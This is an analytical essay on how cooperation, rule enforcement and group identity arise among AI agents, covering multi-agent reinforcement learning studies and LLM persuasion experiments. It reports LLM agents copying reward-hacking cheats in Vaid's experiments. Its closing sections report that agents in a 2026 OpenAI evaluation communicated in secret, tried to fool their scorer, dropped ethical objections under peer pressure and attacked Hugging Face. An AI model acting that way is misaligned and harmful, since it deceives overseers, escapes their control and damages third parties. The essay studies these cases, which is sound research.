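The agents learned this in stages. They first stopped shooting at random, then became better at hitting rule-breakers, and finally ate fewer forbidden berries. The order makes sense because avoiding forbidden berries benefits an agent only once the others reliably punish eating them.

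A third version also banned a harmless kind of berry, so each punishment for eating it took 20 points from the group without preventing any harm. Early in training, agents in this version broke the rules and were punished more often than agents with only the useful rule. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries and spent less time poisoned than those agents, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden.

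The pointless rule helps because it creates more violations early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing. Punishing a harmless violation takes the same skills as punishing a harmful one. An agent has to recognise the colour of a rule-breaker, get within range and aim. Groups with the extra rule were also less likely to relapse into shooting innocent agents.

However, the extra rule raised the group's total score only in the middle of training, and the groups with one rule had caught up by the end. The benefit tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently. A later version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, also concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow norms in general.

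Köster and colleagues' agents learned to enforce and follow rules, but they did not invent any. The software specified which berries were forbidden, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. Nobody tested whether the agents would still avoid the harmless berry if the punishments stopped. Without punishment, eating it would earn the usual 4 points, so a selfish agent would have every reason to start again.

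### Learning the rules from other agents' punishments

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the content of the rules emerges during training. In one of the paper's two games, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone does best if they all plant the same one. But half the agents get double points for red berries and the other half for green, and every agent would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so the others can spot free-riders. Agents can fire a beam at each other, and an agent hit twice in a short time loses 10 points.

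Every agent sees a public record of who fired at whom and who held fire when they had the chance. From this it trains a classifier, a small network that estimates the probability Ψ that the group would punish an agent in a given situation. The agent then receives an extra reward Ω for punishing as the group would:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi \geq 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not punish} \end{cases}$$

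In the main experiments, the penalty β was twice the bonus α.

This produces a bandwagon effect. Suppose agents happen to fire slightly more often at grey agents and at those that planted green early in training. The classifiers learn this pattern, and every agent earns a bonus for firing at the same targets. Planting red becomes the safest choice, so more agents do it, and the others stand out more.

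Compared with ordinary selfish learners, these groups converged more strongly on one colour and collected more reward, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. The improvement came from firing at different targets, since they fired no less often. In the other game, a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, the agents also concentrated on cleaning up one kind.

The same bandwagon effect can also establish a bad rule. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because of what the agents happened to do early in training. The choice was arbitrary, like the conventions in the naming game, but here agents punished those who departed from it.

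Of all these experiments, this one came closest to producing a norm in the full sense, since the agents developed a shared rule and punished violations of it. But Vinitsky and colleagues built in the motive to punish, and they had to stop the classifiers from learning after a certain point. When the classifiers kept learning, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell, possibly because once agents stop breaking a rule, the classifiers get no new examples of punishment and lose the rule they had learned.

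*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes agents that maintained norms without punishment. They learned the rules by watching experienced agents and passed them on as agents joined and left the population. But they were built to follow whatever rules they inferred, so the work doesn't explain why a selfish agent would comply. Vinitsky and colleagues had likewise built the wish to punish into their agents, so neither study shows selfish agents developing both that wish and the willingness to comply on their own.

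### One cooperative agent in a team of five

With language models, researchers can try to introduce a norm through argument. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a single "seed" agent to persuade its teammates to cooperate in the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, each team's members speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. These points are multiplied by three in round five, by five in round eight and by ten in round ten.

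The seed learned by imitation, not from the results of its own games. Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters on about 300,000 example speeches arguing for cooperation. Kimi K2, a larger model, wrote the speeches, which were set in stories about climate policy, vaccines and similar subjects. In new stories, teams of five unmodified Qwen3 agents cooperated 24.8% of the time. Replacing one member with a seed raised this to 62.2%, and teams of only seeds reached 95.6%.

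Part of the increase comes from the seed's own vote. If the unmodified agents voted independently, one guaranteed vote for cooperation would by itself raise the rate from 24.8% to about 45%. The effect varied a lot between stories. In a smaller set of games, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in a story about sharing computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% in one about trade. In teams of ten or fifteen, one seed raised cooperation to at least 98% in both stories.

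There is some direct evidence that a lone seed agent can persuade its teammates. After hearing its arguments, they switched their votes to cooperation 61 times and away from it 28 times. The content of the training also mattered, since a team of five agents fine-tuned on general reasoning problems cooperated only 31% of the time.

Hsing and colleagues also muted the seed, allowing it to announce its vote but not argue for it. Cooperation was then 38%, which they take as proof that the seed's arguments cause the cooperation. But teams with three or four muted seeds cooperated only 50% of the time. Three votes out of five are a majority, so these teams should have cooperated in every round if the seeds voted to cooperate. The muted figures may be averages over both teams, with one always cooperating and the other always defecting. That would also explain why the two teams' combined score in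 these games was 0. If so, the 38% can't be compared with the 62.2%, and it's unclear how much muting the seed mattered.

### What was left after the seeds had gone

Hsing and colleagues tested whether cooperation would last by replacing all the seeds with unmodified agents once teams were cooperating steadily.

| Seeds in the team | Cooperation before removal | Cooperation after removal |
|---|---|---|
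| 1 | 92.6% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 98.1% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 82.5% |

After the seeds left, cooperation fell but stayed far above the 24.8% rate in teams that had never had seeds. The seeds were no longer voting, so their votes can't explain the difference. This is the field's most direct test of whether a cooperative pattern outlasts the agents who introduced it, and much of the pattern did, at least for a while. Games last only ten rounds, so the test provides little evidence about the long run.

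The comparison with 24.8% is also not quite fair, because that figure comes from different stories. Cooperation lasted best in the stories about a pandemic and AI safety, and fell most in one about an election and in the abstract game without a story. In a preliminary test with a prompt that encouraged cooperation, the unmodified Qwen3 model had scored 138 out of 150 in the pandemic story, so the seeds may have contributed little to the lasting cooperation there. The AI safety story is better evidence of their effect, since the same model had scored −42 in it.

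The result also does not show that the remaining agents had internalised a norm. The software cleared the seeds' arguments after each round, but the remaining agents could still see that their team had been cooperating. They may have just continued the pattern, as agents in the naming game did. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the same agents in a fresh game. They did not measure whether the remaining agents objected when a teammate proposed defecting, which would be a sign of a norm rather than a habit.

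Another problem is that the seeds learned to recommend cooperation whatever the other side does. Hsing and colleagues told Kimi K2 to write speeches that stayed cooperative even after the other team had exploited the speaker's team, and they filtered out examples that argued for retaliation. Against a team that always defects, a team that always cooperates loses 150 points over the game, while one that always defects loses 75. According to the study's appendix, the opponent in the main experiments always defected. If so, the seeds raised the two teams' combined score by making their own teammates lose more points. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the summed reward had the same weakness.

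Hsing and colleagues also tested the trained model, without further training, in Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. Agents meet in pairs and agree on trades, but either can then fail to deliver. When every agent was told to exploit others, a population of trained agents completed 91.5% of its trades, compared with 21.6% for a population of unmodified agents. About 85% of the trained agents lived to old age, compared with 13% of the unmodified ones. This is good evidence that the cooperative disposition transferred to a different game, but not that cooperation spread between agents, because every agent in the successful population had been through the training.

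When Hsing and colleagues mixed trained agents with neutral, unmodified ones, cooperation hardly spread. The neutral agents completed 35% of trades with each other with no trained agents present, 30% when two fifths of the population were trained, and 38% when half were. A trained agent in Sugarscape can influence only the agent it is dealing with, whereas one speech in the team game reaches everyone. Neutral agents that had several failed trades early on also became more selfish.

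Persuasion can also spread defection. Hsing and colleagues trained another seed on arguments for defecting and placed it in a team of Llama agents, whose cooperation rate fell from 62% to 13%.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can spread bad behaviour without being trained to do so. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on released models with fixed weights. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which any correct program would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code that gave special answers to particular tests, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. Most of the experiments used copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of which cheated when working alone.

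In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submitted code. An automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for every Claude model, since Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

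The record could lead agents to think cheating is allowed, and it could show them how to cheat. Vaid found evidence for both. Agents that saw no cheat but read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. This supports the idea that agents treat acceptance as permission. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated, probably because the rejected code showed them a method that worked.

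Disapproval from honest teammates reduced cheating if it came early enough. In one experiment with unlabelled code, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater. One warning that the test was faulty reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the automatic check had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In this field's terms, the honest agents were trying to enforce a norm, but the official label largely cancelled the effect of their warnings. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

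Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The habit of cheating seems to have depended on the earlier conversation, and starting a new one mostly removed it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat 70% of the time on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent's record had been empty. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the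 second problem. Vaid leaves open whether the habit would last longer if developers used such conversations as training data, which could build the cheating into a model's weights.

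## Do agents trained together come to act as one group?

Shared identity, in which an agent treats the group's outcome as its own, is hard to confirm because other motives can produce the same behaviour. For example, agents may all copy a teammate's cheat even if none of them is trying to help the team succeed.

A public goods game, which economists use to study cooperation in groups, makes the difference clear. Four agents start with 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 60% and each agent gets a quarter of it, so an agent gets back only 0.4 points for every point it puts in. Each agent ends with 16 points if all four contribute everything, but only 10 if they all keep everything.

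Suppose one agent contributes everything. Its reward may be the group's total, which rises by 0.6 for every point contributed. Or the others may be copies of it, and it may expect them to do whatever it does, so that it is really choosing between 16 points and 10. It may simply favour agents that resemble it. Or it may have taken on the group's aim, and contribute although each point costs it 0.6. Only this last motive is shared identity. Researchers could tell the motives apart by changing the game:

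| Why the agent contributes | Change to the game | What it does then |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward is the group's total | Count only its own points | Stops contributing |
| It expects its copies to choose as it does | Show it the others' choices before it makes its own | Stops contributing |
| It favours agents like itself | Give it teammates unlike itself | Stops contributing |
| It has taken on the group's aim | Make all three changes | Still contributes |

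The test has to take place in a final round, so that nobody can repay the agent later, and without anyone asking it to contribute. An agent trained on the group's total may also keep contributing for a while out of habit, because its weights are the same after its reward changes. Moving it to a game where helping the group takes a different action would reveal such a habit, as it did with Tennant and colleagues' welfare-trained model. Training the agent further on its own points would be an unfair test, because that could also weaken a real concern for the group.

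### Paying language models as a team

Most training for teamwork rewards every agent for the group's result. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with MAGRPO, which adapts group relative policy optimisation to several models at once.

In one task, two small Qwen3 models summarise the same Reddit post. One writes a short summary and the other a detailed one, and neither sees the other's text. A program then scores the two summaries together for suitable lengths, similar vocabulary and the use of linking words. Both models receive this score as their reward.

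Training raised the joint score from 23.2 to 94.5 out of 100. The score for getting the lengths right improved most, from 25.9 to 98.7. Letting untrained models read each other's drafts and try again did not help (22.3). In a second task, where each model wrote half of a paper's introduction, training raised the score from 59.6 to 93.1, but untrained models that wrote one after the other already reached 87.7.

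The models learned to fit their work together without communicating. Their reward fully explains this, and Liu, Liang and colleagues don't suggest otherwise. They write that none of the agents in such teams "is self-interested", so an agent has no interest of its own to give up for the group.

As in Cleanup, a joint reward also benefits free-riders. If one attempt at a post scores 80 and the average attempt scores 60, both models get an advantage of 20, even if one wrote badly and the other wrote well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that MAGRPO does not directly address free-riding. The survey also lists a method that adds a reward for each agent's own contribution, calculated using Shapley values, a formula from game theory based on how much the result improves when a particular agent joins.

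Training agents together can still teach them to collaborate when training with a fixed partner does not. In a simplified experiment in *MAPoRL* (2025), two agents decided over 10 or 20 turns whether to collaborate. An agent trained with a fixed partner tended to avoid collaborating, even when the partner collaborated 70% of the time. Agents trained together collaborated significantly more, from the first turn on. An agent gains less by collaborating with a fixed partner, because that partner can't respond to good behaviour. A partner that is also learning can respond, which gives self-interested agents a reason to cooperate, and they could do so without adopting a common aim.

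### Copies and look-alikes

Developers often run many copies of one model side by side, which gives agents a special reason to cooperate. If four copies are certain to make the same choice in the public goods game, even a selfish copy should contribute everything. But copies can also all defect at once, as Anthropic's agents did.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models treat supposed copies of themselves differently. They had four models play a repeated public goods game, and told them either that they were playing against "another AI agent" or that they were playing against themselves. What the models were told significantly changed how much they cooperated, across different settings. Long and Teplica warn that such hidden discrimination could increase or decrease cooperation among agents.

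The experiment measures the effect of a label. A model might contribute more to its copies because it expects them to match its choice, or because it sees helping them as helping itself. It might contribute less because it expects them to be selfish. Showing the model the others' contributions before it chose would remove the first reason for contributing more, but not the second.

Agents can also cooperate selectively with similar agents out of pure self-interest. *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows how. Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each sees a single number that measures how differently they behave. If both follow the rule "cooperate if the difference is small", each gets 3 under the usual payoffs. An agent that switched to constant defection would get 5 if its partner still cooperated. But the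 switch raises the number the partner sees, so the partner defects and both get 1, which means neither agent gains by abandoning the rule.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a single number measuring how similar the agents are can support the same cooperative outcomes as letting them read each other's code. Small neural networks could also learn to cooperate this way after first practising with copies of themselves and random opponents. This behaviour is useful, but the agent is protecting its own payoff, so it would cooperate with a similar stranger and defect against a teammate unlike itself.

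### The case for "organic alignment"

Softmax, a San Francisco start-up founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, wants to deliberately train agents towards a shared identity. Its mission statement, *Align to flourish*, defines organic alignment as what happens when individuals who depend on one another take on a shared goal, the healthy development and flourishing of the whole group. The analogy is with the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do very different things day to day but ultimately both work for the organism. Shear adds that the members keep their individual identities, as people in a good team do.

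Softmax contrasts organic alignment with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI system follows a person's intent or a set of rules. Softmax objects that the person or the rules may be wrong, and that this matters more as the system gets smarter, so control "works best when the AI is weak and you need it least". Organic alignment is supposed to improve with intelligence, because a smarter agent is better at working out its role among others. Softmax plans to start with small groups of agents in simple game worlds. If these become aligned, each group will act as a single larger agent in the next round of training, and the process will repeat until the agents can join groups that include people.

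In *Red Button, Blue Button*, Agarwal (2026) bases an argument on a poll that spread on Twitter. Everyone privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Pressing red is always safe for the individual, but saving everyone requires either more than half to press blue or everyone to press red, and the first is far easier to achieve.

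According to Agarwal, language models that answer quickly often choose blue, while those that reason at length more often choose red. Agarwal acknowledges that small changes in wording also change the answers. The suspected cause is training on mathematics and code, which teaches a model to treat everything else as fixed and find the best move. Naive multi-agent training has the same flaw.

The proposed remedy is to train models in environments where reputation, broken trust and bargaining have real consequences. Models had read a great deal of code before reinforcement learning, but they became much more reliable programmers once they could run their code and see whether it worked. They have also read a great deal about cooperation and, by analogy, would need to see the results of their actions to become reliable at it.

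The analogy with software tests supports training agents in social environments, but it doesn't show that they will come to share an identity. A test suite checks that the program works, which is what the developer wants, but a game's score only measures points, which a selfish agent can also earn if it understands the others. Agarwal wants to reward agents for staying in cooperative equilibria that hold up when they face incentives, but doesn't specify a reward that would distinguish commitment to cooperating from self-interested calculation.

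### Cogs vs Clips

In *The Alignment League Benchmark*, Softmax presents a set of games it built to measure progress. In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, agents called Cogs run a colony on an asteroid. They gather resources, manage their energy, operate assembly machines together and recapture facilities from a rogue swarm called the Clips. The Cogs try to produce and protect objects called HEARTs, and the whole team gets one score.

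The Cogs can't talk. They can only move around and display symbols, such as a heart or "100". So an agent has to guess from little evidence what its teammates are doing, and act in ways they can interpret.

Softmax estimates how much an agent helps its team by drawing teams at random from a population of agents. Suppose the teams that include a certain agent average 12 points and the teams without it average 9. Over enough random teams, the luck of having good teammates evens out, so the 3 extra points are a fair estimate of what the agent adds. This design is sensible because an agent that keeps changing teams can't rely on habits shared only with particular teammates. Agents that train together can score well through such habits, as they did in Overcooked.

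The benchmark measures how good a teammate an agent is, which Softmax equates with organic alignment. But every Cog's reward is the team's score, so helping the team also earns it points. Softmax could test for shared identity by offering one Cog a private bonus for an action that harms the colony. Softmax also plans later games in which agents develop their own goals and play with people. The benchmark's presentation reports no results, so the case for organic alignment still rests on argument.

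### Good teammates with bad aims

An agent may understand its teammates and coordinate well with them but still have terrible goals. The same skills would help it manipulate them. A group can also be loyal to its members and ruthless towards everyone else, as a cartel is.

Softmax answers that control is no safer, because whoever is in charge may also have bad aims, and that the group should eventually include people. Shear and Bloomin return to this dispute in *Origins of Trust*, an October 2026 essay. Softmax's *Essays and research* introduces it by claiming that every plan for alignment ends with AI systems that people trust, and that there are two theories of where this trust comes from. Softmax's criticism of control is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a group's aims would be good. Agarwal concedes this, pointing out that human societies have cooperated in slavery and factory farming.

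A single defector may also wreck a group whose members trust each other. The comparison with the body raises this objection, since cancer cells stop working for the organism. Agarwal brings up cancer too, and adds that agents might get better at defecting and hiding their motives in an arms race. The reply is that a good norm should not require everyone to be perfectly good. Agents should cooperate with others who cooperate, while reputation, audits and institutions keep them in check. This is plausible, but it makes cooperation depend largely on outside incentives rather than the agents' shared aim. Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy agents kept almost all their promises under the threat of punishment, but still broke one when they stood to gain from it.

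Agarwal also argues that coexistence may be unavoidable, because even a single very powerful system would have to live with people, institutions and other AI systems. That makes social skill worth training, whether or not agents come to share a group's aims.

### An identity score that hardly moved

Hsing and colleagues tried to measure a change in identity directly. In their Sugarscape simulation, each agent had an "identity leaning" between −1 (pure self-interest) and 1 (pure altruism). After each encounter, the agent could adjust its score by up to 0.1 depending on how fair it thought the encounter was. All the agents in this test started at −0.8, with instructions to exploit others.

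Scores rose by an average of 0.046 among agents trained to argue for cooperation and 0.002 among unmodified agents. Hsing and colleagues take this as a sign that the training instilled a disposition that reshapes an agent's beliefs. But the trained agents' increase was less than half of one permitted adjustment, and it left their average at about −0.75, still close to pure self-interest. They also completed far more trades, so they had more fair encounters to react to.

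These agents completed nearly all their trades, even though their scores were still in the exploiter range. Either the score is a poor measure of what motivates them, or they cooperated for reasons that have little to do with identity. In either case, the scale measures how selfish or altruistic an agent is, and an agent can be kind to each trading partner without thinking of itself as part of a group.

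### Agents that gave up their own tasks

The most striking case of AI agents giving something up for a group happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on an unapproved board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

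Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Many agents had cheated to get an answer but believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. They wanted to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

The agents divided up the work and called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective". They also deferred to each other. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent dropped its objection and carried on. Deference sometimes restrained them too. One agent asked the group for permission to email the owner of a dataset and gave up the idea when another agent objected.

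The coordinators recruited volunteers for experiments in which an agent had to risk ruining its own run. METR describes one recruit that still had a very large budget left for its task but, after others urged it on, concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another first agreed because "We should obey collective", then tried to delay by two hours. A peer pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the results would save hundreds of others. The recruit noted a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided that the benefit to the whole group was greater. METR could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

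Other agents put their own task first. The agent that had invented one of these experiments prepared to run it on itself, then cancelled minutes before finishing. It judged that the group would learn little and that the experiment put its own task at too much risk. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling it "clearly unethical".

### Subagent training and simpler explanations

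OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces part of this behaviour to training. The company trains its leading models to launch subagents (helper agents that take on parts of a task) and exchange information with them through an official tool. This training rewards collaboration. OpenAI believes the habit then generalised, because in rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to collaborate, and training reinforced this. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

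This is an explanation of why the agents communicated. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, says OpenAI thinks subagent training also made agents defer to each other. This is plausible, since a subagent's job is to do what another agent assigns. But OpenAI's two reports link subagent training only to collaboration, and METR's investigation did not cover the causes in training. Nobody has published a comparison of models with and without subagent training.

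Much of what happened can be explained without loyalty to a group. METR had a language model label why 100 agents joined the attack at its peak, allowing several reasons for each. The model labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other runs. Only 21 mentioned helping peers or strengthening the collective. METR did not check these labels closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, was one of the two models involved in the incident. METR warns that the analysis may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

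It also matters which agents found the board. More than 90% of the agents already active on it joined the attack, but they were a small fraction of all the agents OpenAI had launched. Anderson suggests that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the group may have given these agents an excuse to cheat more than it gave them a new aim.

Both recruits also thought they were giving up almost nothing, because they believed they had already spoiled their chances. They were wrong, since OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. But generosity depends on what an agent believes it is giving up, so their sacrifices were not very generous.

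i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three hypotheses about these sacrifices from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Training to be agreeable may make models give in to pressure. Models may also be imitating the solidarity described in human writing, or training with shared rewards may have taught them to put the group first. The two recruits fit the first hypothesis best, since both hesitated until others pushed them.

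The agents' similarity probably helped too. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model. METR noticed that agents often understood very terse messages at once, perhaps because the sender was the same model doing a similar task. Copies facing the same obstacle may also choose the same plan without having to persuade each other.

METR noticed no free-riding, and this is the observation hardest to explain by self-interest. A method for fooling the scorer would have helped everyone, so a selfish agent should have worked on its own task and waited for the others to find one. Instead, agents shared discoveries that did nothing for them, and often took on a job for the group without much thought about whether this would help their own task. Some called their help altruistic. This is the best evidence for shared identity in the incident, but an agent trained to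 accept assignments from other agents would behave much the same way, and the lack of deliberation points towards that explanation.

A proper test would give agents tasks they could solve, let them see that helping the group would mean failing at their own tasks, and put them under no pressure from other agents. It would also mix different models, to rule out agents simply favouring copies of themselves. Researchers can't easily run this test on the model behind the incident, because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access. They could still compare two versions of another model, one with subagent training and one without. Anderson notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated with other agents without permission in a British government test. Knowing whether Anthropic uses similar training would help show how easily the behaviour arises.

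OpenAI is now building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. Anderson points out that this could go too far, because an agent that holds firmly to its own task will resist a rogue group but may also resist people who try to correct it. Softmax's approach has the opposite problem, since an agent that readily takes on a group's aims needs some way to tell which groups deserve it. The agents that together broke into another company in July also helped their peers generously.
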